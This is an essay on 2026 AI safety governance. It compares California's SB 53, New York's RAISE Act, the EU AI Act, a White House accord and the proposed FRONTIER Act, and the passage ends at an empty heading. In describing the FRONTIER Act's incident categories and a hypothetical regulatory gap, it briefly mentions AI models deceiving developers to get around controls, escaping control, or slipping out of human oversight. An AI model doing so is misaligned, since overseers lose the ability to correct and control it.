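# Partial AI safety measures: whether governance will be a patchwork, and what would make a patchwork adequate

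## What is meant by a patchwork, and by a comprehensive regime

Partial AI safety measures are rules, agreements and practices that reduce some of the risks of advanced artificial intelligence but not others. At the end of 2026, most of the measures governing the most capable AI systems are partial: a few US state laws, one large European Union act, voluntary accords, the companies' own safety policies and some limited international agreements. Different bodies made these at different times for different reasons, and nobody is in charge of the whole. Such a collection is usually called a patchwork.

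Whether a patchwork will last or be replaced by something more unified is a separate question from whether it could be adequate. Adequate here means that it leaves a risk no higher than some stated target, and that the evidence is good enough to believe this. A patchwork may be all that is politically achievable and still fall well short of what safety needs, or governments may build a single comprehensive regime even though a patchwork would have been enough.

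Writers on the subject often move from predicting that governance will be a patchwork to claiming that a patchwork would be adequate. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) predict that the world will get several overlapping institutions instead of one, and then argue that this arrangement suits AI well. Both claims may be right, but they need separate evidence. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) are more careful. They expect fragmentation to persist for now but leave open whether it will prove "self-organising or simply inadequate".

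### The terms

A partial measure is a rule, agreement or practice that reduces some AI risks, from some actors, in some places or at some stages, but not all. A patchwork is a set of partial measures that different bodies have made, with no single authority responsible for the whole. A comprehensive regime is one binding system that covers all the relevant developers and risks, with an authority able to enforce it.

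The relevant developers are mostly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Because "most capable" is too imprecise for a law, laws usually define these developers by training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model, and sometimes also by revenue. One example is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House introduced in July 2026. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would count anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier developer. Heavier duties would fall on a "large" developer, with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years. The heaviest would fall on a "very large" developer, for which the revenue and spending thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion respectively.

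Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass death or comparable damage, and each law sets its own threshold. The FRONTIER Act sets it at 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion or more in property damage, in a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributes. The incident must also come about in one of three ways: the model helps someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would amount to a serious crime, without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. Fifty casualties is far fewer than most people picture when they hear "catastrophe". A safeguard that works against incidents of that size may do nothing against one that kills millions, so it means little to say that a law "covers catastrophic risk" without giving its threshold.

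"Comprehensive" also has other meanings. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI applies it to the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft of a national bill on frontier models from the same two House members. The definition above is stricter, because no country's statute qualifies while capable developers work beyond its reach. Stimson Center's *AI Regulation* uses the word for a single law that tries to govern every application of AI, and argues against such a law because AI is too varied and changes too fast. The definition above is narrower than that, since a regime against catastrophe can leave lending algorithms and parole decisions to others. An argument that no single law could govern all of AI therefore doesn't show that a comprehensive regime for catastrophic risk is impossible.

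A comprehensive regime is not necessarily a good one. Cihon and his co-authors warn that a central institution could be a "brittle dinosaur", symbolic and hard to replace. They also treat centralisation as a matter of degree. World trade is highly but not entirely centralised under the World Trade Organization, and environmental diplomacy is much less so. Patchwork and comprehensive regime are likewise best read as two ends of a range.

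### Three things people call a patchwork

In American politics, people mostly use "patchwork" to complain about the burden of differing state rules. In November 2025, President Trump called for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). (Preemption means that federal law overrides state law.) The White House argues, in Quartz's summary, that differing state rules slow American companies down and help China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

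The complaint has some substance. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel in December 2026, the association's head, Matt Schruers, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. But the complaint is that rules differ, so any uniform rule would resolve it. A single weak national law would end the patchwork in Schruers's sense and could still leave every dangerous gap open.

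Scholars of international relations use "patchwork" to describe institutions. Cihon and his co-authors define fragmentation as a patchwork of international organisations that work on the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. Such organisations can unintentionally work against each other. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, under which countries replaced ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so the protocol conflicted with climate treaties for decades until negotiators amended it.

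The technical name for this kind of arrangement is a regime complex. Kal Raustiala and David Victor coined the term in 2004, in work on plant genetic resources, for "partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions" that govern one issue. Scholars dispute whether the lack of hierarchy belongs in the definition. Orsini (2023), in *Regime Complexes as a Model of Multilateral Governance*, presents the original alongside a rival definition from 2013, which instead requires three or more regimes with overlapping membership and potentially problematic interactions. Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, reply that the lack of hierarchy drives the politics, because when two institutions' rules conflict, there is no agreed way to decide which one prevails, so governments and companies use whichever forum suits them.

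Their version is more useful for AI because it distinguishes the American patchwork from the international one. Within a country, a court, a legislature or an election can settle which rule prevails. Congress, for example, could harmonize the state laws with one statute if it had the votes. No one has that power over national governments. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) describes the actors in global AI governance as having divergent incentives and "no common set of plans". The disorder need not be permanent. Orsini describes regime complexes that move from atomisation through competition to a division of labour, and occasionally to an integrated system, though many never get that far.

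In what follows, "patchwork" mainly means a set of incomplete safeguards against one danger, where the worry is about the gaps. This differs from the two senses above, and a set of laws can easily be a patchwork in one sense but not another. If fifty states passed identical laws that all ignored the theft of model weights (the files that contain a trained model), companies would face no conflicting requirements, but the laws would do nothing to prevent theft. Fifty different laws might be very hard to comply with and still leave no gaps when taken together.

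### Five ways to be partial

A measure can fall short along five dimensions. The examples are invented.

- By territory: a country demands a licence for every very large training run, and a developer rents a data centre across the border and trains there.
- By actor: a law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a start-up with rich backers and no customers trains an equally capable model.
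- By type of risk: a regulator makes laboratories test whether their models could help someone grow a pathogen, and has no rule about models that try to escape their developers' control.
- By stage: a law requires safety tests before release. A laboratory keeps its new model unreleased for eight months and uses it to write the laboratory's own code.
- By force: six companies promise to halt training if a model fails certain tests. One company's model fails, the company carries on, and nobody can fine it.

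Real measures tend to be partial in several of these ways at once, and their coverage can differ from clause to clause. The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to publish a report when it deploys a new model, but only large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and only very large ones would have to retain an outside verifier. Whether the bill covers internal use also depends on the clause, because the report is tied to deployment, but emergency orders could stop a model that is still in development or used only inside the company.

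Force is probably the easiest dimension to misjudge. It has at least three grades: a voluntary commitment, a duty only to disclose, and a binding limit on conduct. A disclosure law legally binds a company to publish, but a company that publishes an alarming report and changes nothing may have complied in full. A voluntary scheme can seem more binding than it is when a government runs it. Chesterman notes that in mid-2026 the US administration provided for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, but that the arrangement was voluntary and its benchmarking process classified. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called existing international initiatives "a patchwork of guiding principles" and found them mostly voluntary, which more signatories would not change.

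### Patchwork and defence in depth

Engineers who don't trust any one safeguard use defence in depth, which means deliberately placing several layers on the same route to harm so that the failure of one does not cause the harm. People sometimes describe a patchwork as defence in depth, or excuse it on those grounds, but "defence in depth" refers to how the measures are arranged, while "patchwork" refers to who made them.

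A single company can build defence in depth without a patchwork by training its model to refuse questions about nerve agents, filtering the answers, and having staff review suspicious accounts. If five governments instead pass one rule each, on nerve agents, cyberattacks, stolen weights, fraud and loss of control respectively, the result is a patchwork with only one layer on each route to harm, so any single failure leaves a route open. If all five had legislated about nerve agents, that route would have five layers and the other four would have none. A patchwork can end up deep by luck or imitation, but ensuring depth requires someone to count the layers on each route, and a patchwork by definition has no one responsible for doing so.

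### Three hard cases

As a first example, suppose a region passes a law that covers every kind of catastrophic risk at every stage, with real penalties. The EU's act is the closest existing law, though it is less tidy. The hypothetical law would still be one large patch rather than a comprehensive regime, because it is limited to one region. It could apply to foreign developers who want to sell there, even those with no office in the region, if the region made safety duties a condition of sale. But it could not easily reach a model that a foreign developer trains and uses at home without offering it for sale in the region. The law's territorial gap is therefore small for released models but large for training and internal use.

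A federal floor that leaves state law standing is harder to classify. *Federal Floors, Ceilings, and the Benefits of Federalism's Institutional Diversity* (Buzbee 2008) gives the standard definitions. A floor permits state rules that are stricter than the federal one but not laxer, while a ceiling rules out stricter ones. The US Clean Water Act, an example that ChangeLab Solutions uses, sets a floor, and some states require cleaner water than it does. Floors and ceilings both presuppose a federal rule, as *Null Preemption* (2010) points out. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted down 99 to 1 in July 2025 was neither, because it would have barred state rules without setting a federal standard.

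As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have set a ceiling by barring states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas (transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting). In November 2026 Trahan, one of the two sponsors, released a revised summary that turns the clause into a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which state laws are "more protective". For example, a state rule that requires incident reports within a day but exempts internal use is not obviously more protective than a federal rule that allows three days and exempts nothing.

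A company's lawyers would call a federal floor with state laws above it a patchwork, since the rules still differ from state to state. Whether it is a patchwork in the safety sense depends entirely on the floor. If the federal minimum covered every relevant risk and stage, and an agency enforced it, the country would have a comprehensive regime within its borders, even if some states had stricter laws. If the floor covered only three topics, it would be a partial measure, and the state laws would add other partial measures to it.

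The choice of floor or ceiling also affects how gaps close later. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, calls a ceiling a "unitary federal choice" and argues that it can freeze regulation, because the single decision-maker may be captured by industry, slow, or working from old information, and no other body is allowed to correct it. The argument for a ceiling is that companies can plan around one known rule, and Buzbee grants that ceilings have their place. His worry looks stronger the faster the technology moves. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, raised the same objection at the December panel, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" about a proposal that would restrict the states for only three years.

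A strict and well-policed treaty that every state but one has joined is still a partial measure if the missing state hosts a developer able to train frontier models, because the definition depends on the share of capable developers covered, not the number of member states. A treaty between two governments could come closer to a comprehensive regime than one among 190 if those two hosted all the capable developers. Chesterman would resist relying on that for long. He thinks the strongest argument for including everyone is that a regime must be global to be effective, and he notes that companies tend to seek out more permissive jurisdictions. In five years, more states may host capable developers than do today.

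The members could try to bring the holdout in, but Cihon and his co-authors describe a trade-off in all multilateral agreements between breadth (wide participation) and depth (strict commitments). Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later left anyway. An AI treaty that won over its holdout by replacing limits with pledges would no longer be partial by territory, but it would become partial by force. Whether that made anyone safer would depend on what the holdout had been about to do.

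## What the measures of 2026 cover and what they leave out

No AI treaty of that kind exists. The measures in place at the end of 2026 address much the same dangers but differ greatly in what they require. Requiring a company to publish a safety plan, for example, is very different from requiring it to switch off a model when an official orders it to.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), it was likely to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its obligations fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenues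 above $500 million. The statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers "foreseeable and material" risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits those risks. It must also update the framework every year and report its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state (ZwillGen, 2025). Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, normally within 15 days. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) also protects employees who report violations. The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025), which the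 statute caps at $1 million per violation.

Nobody in the state government decides whether a framework is strict enough. A company complies by keeping to the framework it publishes, even a thin one, and breaks the law by falling short of it. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. The main pressure to promise more is embarrassment, since anyone can compare a thin framework with a rival's.

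In September 2026, California enacted two laws on outside assessment of AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists SB 813 as chapter 179 of that year's statutes. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The sponsor's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney), describes SB 813 as the first framework of its kind in the country. On these descriptions, the two laws set rules for audits but do not require them, so a developer that hires no auditor faces no penalty. California statutes signed in September normally take effect on the following 1 January, so neither law is likely to have changed anything yet.

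New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to start registering in November 2026, according to WXXI News and Mondaq. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* gives the act's threshold for catastrophic risk as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Those figures match the text legislators passed in 2025, before amendments brought the law closer to California's.

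DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as similar to the other two laws but the only one of the three to require third-party audits. In early June, DLA Piper expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign it soon, and by July the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan was listing it among the state statutes that a federal bill would override. Neither source gives the law's start date or penalties, so it is too early to count the Illinois audits as a working safeguard. Virginia's law on independent verifiers only tells state officials to study the idea.

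### The European Union's act

The EU's AI Act requires more of developers than any American law in force. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them. Any provider that puts such a model on the European market must keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training data.

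The EU AI Act imposes heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can designate other models. The Act defines systemic risk by effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society at large, and sets no casualty figure. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

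The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider if it refuses. This power covers only the European market.

### Company frameworks, the White House accord and the US–China channel

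Several frontier developers had written safety frameworks before any law required them. Most of the frameworks name some dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. The company tests new models for these capabilities and promises stronger safeguards, or sometimes a halt, if it finds them. It chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results, and it can later rewrite the framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and explain any significant changes, but it doesn't stop them from weakening those frameworks.

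President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and carries no penalty. Trump described it as an agreement to "self-police" (Associated Press, September 2026).

Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, in a commentary published in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, point out that the accord commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems but not to reporting them to a regulator. It also sets no reporting deadlines. A separate White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways for the government to receive reports of breaches and hacking, but it has no regulatory powers. External auditors could still make the accord useful, depending on what they can see, whom they report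 to and who pays them. Lee and Hedlin argue that an industry association or a government agency should choose and pay the auditors.

The US–China agreement applies only to the two governments and binds them loosely. War on the Rocks (2026) compares the two sides' accounts of the September summit. The American account includes a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November 2026, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese account says that the countries can continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and jointly prevent misuse, and that AI must stay under human control. Neither the dialogue nor the channel has any enforcement or verification.

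War on the Rocks treats both as confidence-building measures, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, rather than as arms control. Such measures can be useful, as when American officials used the hotline to avoid miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. But such measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement of this type.

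A more immediate problem for the AI channel is that neither government may have much information to send through it. Lee and Hedlin note that no US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Reports under SB 53 go to California's state government, and the federal government receives them only if the state passes them on. China's government has far more power over its companies but has spread oversight across several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of China's best evaluators work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

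### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The FRONTIER Act would fill several of these gaps, but it isn't law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to House committees on 23 July and then stayed in Energy and Commerce. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

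The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of most of the scheme. Frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they have good reason to believe that one has occurred. Such incidents would include:

- someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights
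- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Each violation of these rules would cost up to $1 million, and each further day would count as a new violation.

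Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check that they were following their own frameworks. "Very large" developers would also have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's precautions were adequate, which no one does under SB 53. It would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to reply to any recommended corrections, and the IVO would have seven more days to give its opinion of the reply.

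The bill leaves later regulations to settle the "circumstances mandating corrective action" and doesn't itself require the company to make the corrections. Under its benchmark, mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model expected to do enormous good could be allowed to carry a very large risk.

The company would choose its own IVO, which creates a conflict of interest. The bill tries to manage this with independence rules, licences that the government can revoke, and annual reports by Congress's audit office. It also shields IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may persuade more firms to become IVOs, but it also removes one reason for them to work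 carefully.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. If the bill became law in January 2027 and the Under Secretary took the full 180 days, compulsory assessments could not begin before mid-2028.

The bill differs most from the state laws in its emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover altered copies of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Fines could reach $10 million per violation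 per day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

This would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The case for making it the only way is fairly strong. The Institute for Law & AI criticises the government for currently relying on older powers that were not written for frontier AI and that give the affected company no due process. But if the Secretary hesitated or misjudged the danger, no one else in the executive branch could act on that ground. The power would also be hard to use against a danger that grew slowly and never clearly became imminent.

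### Section 9(b), the three-year freeze and the November rewrite

Section 9(b) of the bill would limit state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as its targets. But the clause forbids only "new" obligations, and the bill doesn't define the word, so California could argue that SB 53, which is already in force, isn't new. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people and businesses that use AI, their protections for children, and control over their own purchases.

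The July bill puts no time limit on this restriction, but it would restrict the states in fewer areas than the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft of June 2026. The three-year freeze that Doug Fiefia and others criticise comes from that draft. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Section 121 of the draft would have overridden any state law that specifically targeted the development of AI models, and would have expired after three years. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against it.

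The July bill also cut the draft's usual deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, added the emergency orders, and dropped a section that protected whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that employees would have no channel for reporting violations. This matters because an outside auditor sees only the records and people it asks for, and an employee may know what it should ask about.

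Besides turning section 9(b) into a floor, Trahan's November rewrite would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. These details come from Politico's reporting, as summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes. By 29 November, Trahan had published a section-by-section summary but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast.

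### The measures against seven functions

The table shows what each measure does about seven functions that a full set of safeguards would probably need. A dash means the measure does not provide for that function. Liability here means having to compensate people for harm, so ordinary fines for breaking a law don't count.

| Measure and status in December 2026 | Disclosure | Outside audit | Incident reporting | Power to stop | Liability for harm | Security of model weights | International verification |
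|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Public framework and model reports | — | To the state, usually within 15 days | — | — | Company sets, publishes and follows its own practices | — |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted; normal start January 2027) | — | Rules and registry for auditors, no duty to hire one | — | — | — | — | — |
| New York RAISE Act (main duties from January 2027) | Public safety protocols | — | To the state, within 72 hours | — | — | Through the company's own protocols | — |
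| Illinois SB 315 (passed; start date unclear) | Similar to California's | Required | Similar to California's | — | — | Similar to California's | — |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | To regulators and business users, part of it public | Commission can evaluate models itself or appoint experts | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU | — | "Adequate" protection for models with systemic risk | — |
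| White House accord (signed, voluntary) | — | Promised | — | — | — | — | — |
| Company frameworks (in use, partly binding through SB 53) | Usually public | Varies | Varies | Company's own promise to pause, in some | — | Company's own standard | — |
| US–China dialogue and channel (agreed, not binding) | — | — | Between governments, no fixed duty | — | — | — | — |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Public framework and model reports | Annual audit, plus an IVO for the very largest | To the Commerce Department, within 72 hours | Emergency orders | — | Framework must cover it | — |

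None of the measures in the table covers international verification or liability. Neither government can use them to check what the other's developers are doing. An injured person can still sue under general state law, which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place, but would have to prove fault and causation in a field with little precedent. Europe has a separate product liability directive that treats software as a product and is due to take effect in national law by 9 December 2026. Two proposals in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act, would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring.

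The power to stop a model is almost as rare. Of the measures in force, only the EU's gives a public authority this power, and it covers only the European market. Besides the FRONTIER Act, proposals in Congress include the planned AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency existed. China's government may not need a new law to stop a model. Lee and Hedlin report that it has sent officials into laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

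The entries in the column on model weights overstate how much the measures require. The American laws require companies to describe their own security practices, and the European law requires "adequate" protection. None specifies what kind of attacker the protection should withstand, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

### Models in internal use and developers below the thresholds

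A developer can use a model inside the company for months before releasing it, and some routes to catastrophe, including theft of the weights and loss of control, don't depend on release. California's SB 53 covers part of this period. A large developer's framework must address risks from internal use, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of them. But the state can't order the company to stop using the model, and the company's report on a new model isn't due until release. Developers' duties under EU law mostly begin when a model goes on the market.

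The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the government a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. IVOs would have to examine internal use as well as releases, and emergency orders could stop internal use. For now, a model running only inside an American laboratory is subject to little beyond California's reporting duties and the company's own promises.

Developers below the thresholds are mostly free of these rules. None of the American frontier laws applies to a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, and the Commission can add models below it, so the Act could still reach a small developer that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold, which makes sense if the main worry is that ordinary models will outgrow it as computing gets cheaper.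 But the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold if better algorithms made the same dangerous capabilities possible with less computing.

The revenue tests leave another gap. A laboratory could raise $12 billion from investors, spend nearly all of it on training, and never sell anything. It would not be a large developer under SB 53, whose size test is based only on revenue, or under the FRONTIER Act, which requires both high spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. The laboratory would have to report critical incidents, and the government could stop its model in an emergency. But it would not need a framework, audit or IVO, or have to report regularly on internal use.

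The accord is only a promise, and it covers only its six signatories. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights without offering a service in Europe or the United States is largely beyond the reach of every law in the table. Lee and Hedlin describe a voluntary framework for open models that the Chinese company Z.ai and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI are preparing. It would sort models into those that are safe to publish in full, those that need staged access for vetted researchers, and those that developers should hold back until a review is complete.

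### How large the state patchwork is

Few measures bear on catastrophic risk, but the debate in Washington is about state AI laws of every kind. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state bills as evidence of fifty states going in fifty directions. Commonplace, a conservative magazine, answers with a count by the Institute for Family Studies, which found that states enacted 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them, or 12 percent, regulate how private businesses develop or use AI. Most of the others fund research, create task forces, or clarify that existing laws on child sexual abuse material apply to AI-generated images.

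This is good evidence that counting bills exaggerates the problem. It doesn't show how heavy the burden is, because companies may build their products around the strictest rule in a large state, as Commonplace acknowledges. The count also stops at the end of 2025, so it leaves out the Illinois law and Connecticut's broad AI law of 2026.

By contrast, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. Broadband Breakfast notes that the association supplied its own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

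Wagener's $600 billion estimate covers all state AI laws, including rules about hiring software and chatbots. Even if it is right, it is a poor guide to the cost of frontier laws such as SB 53, which apply to a handful of companies, so someone could accept the estimate and still support SB 53.

### The testing bodies

Governments need people who can test a frontier model to check a company's claims, license an IVO or decide whether a risk is imminent. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, at $15 million, about a sixth of the nearly $90 million they give for Britain's AI Security Institute. Yet American developers produced 59 notable models last year and British developers produced one, according to a count they cite from Stanford's AI Index.

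The two bodies don't have identical jobs, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much testing each can do. The British institute also depends largely on companies' cooperation to see their models before release. Still, $15 million is a small sum for an office that might have to check the work of companies spending billions. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the American centre from 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. Trahan's summary of the July bill includes no comparable sum, even though the bill would have the Commerce Department license the verifiers and decide when to stop a model.

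## Will the outcome be a patchwork?

The gaps in the measures of 2026 would matter less if something more complete were about to replace them. There are roughly four ways things could go:

- a binding global regime, in which the governments that host capable developers accept enforceable limits on what those developers may build, and some body checks that everyone keeps to them
- comprehensive national laws without a global regime, in which each of the main AI powers covers every catastrophic risk at home but they agree on little with one another
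- a lasting patchwork, in which partial measures like today's come and go and some gaps stay open throughout
- very little regulation, in which governments repeal, override or stop enforcing most of the present rules.

Even strict national laws would leave the world with a patchwork, since each would cover only the developers within its reach. If the United States and China each passed a law much stronger than the FRONTIER Act, neither could send inspectors to check that the other enforced its law against a laboratory doing military work. Each government would also suspect the other of relaxing its rules, which would be a reason to relax its own. That world would probably still be much safer than the present one. The forecast "it will be a patchwork" fits both worlds, so it is not very informative unless the forecaster adds how strong the national laws will be.

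### The argument in five premises

No single author makes the whole argument for expecting a patchwork. Put together from several, it goes like this:

1. Rival states will not accept binding limits on each other's terms.
2. Legislatures deal with separate harms in separate bills, through committees that guard their jurisdictions.
3. AI changes faster than anyone can write a broad statute or treaty.
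4. Comprehensive regimes in other fields have been rare, late or narrow.
5. These obstacles will last through the period that matters, meaning the years in which developers first build systems able to cause a catastrophe.

If rival states don't agree to binding rules in time, there will be no global regime, whatever Congress does. Slow and divided legislatures mainly affect national laws.

The factors on the list, such as rivalry, turf wars and slow drafting, are as compatible with very little regulation as with a patchwork. The argument also requires that many rules already exist and that the obstacles to passing a law make it hard to get rid of one, which its proponents rarely state. For example, a Congress that can't agree on a federal standard will also struggle to agree on overriding California's.

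### Rival governments

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that none of the main powers has a good reason to push for a treaty the others could accept. The United States hosts most frontier developers and controls much of the chip supply, so it could change how companies build AI mostly through its own laws and has little to ask of other countries. A Chinese proposal would make Washington suspicious of every country that joined it. Middle powers have no leverage, know less about AI than the governments they would want to constrain, and could look as if they only wanted to catch up.

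Verification makes this worse, because an inspector checking a limit on training may need access to model weights, training records or chip inventories, which both governments increasingly guard as strategic secrets. Leicht grants that researchers have made such checks more technically feasible, but he doesn't think this has made them any more acceptable to a suspicious government.

Other writers reach similar conclusions in less detail. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that AI may one day need a global system but says there is "currently no path to achieving it". Cihon and colleagues point out that the leading AI powers have also resisted international rules on landmines and cyberwarfare. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, predicts that countries will cooperate on technical standards for commercial systems while developing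 military and intelligence systems in secret. He bases this partly on trade and energy links between the EU and Russia, which outlasted years of political crisis. Much of that trade collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so commercial cooperation may be less durable than he suggests.

All this assumes that a limit on one side is a gain for the other, as it was with battleships. But an AI system that escapes its developers' control is a danger to the country that built it, and a government that believed this would have its own reasons to want limits. Rivals have also accepted intrusive inspection before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and stationed inspectors at each other's missile plants. But both kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so they gave up less than a country surrendering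 a lead in AI might.

Leicht's claim is best read as describing what governments believe now, which he expects to change. He thinks most countries protested so little when the Biden administration sorted the world into three tiers for access to American chips because their diplomats had not grasped what AI might mean for them. He also says the United States has no regulatory standard to export. A law like the FRONTIER Act would give it one, and American companies bound by strict rules at home would have a reason to want their foreign competitors bound by the same rules. The premise about rival states therefore depends partly on whether Congress passes such a law.

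### Committees and separate harms

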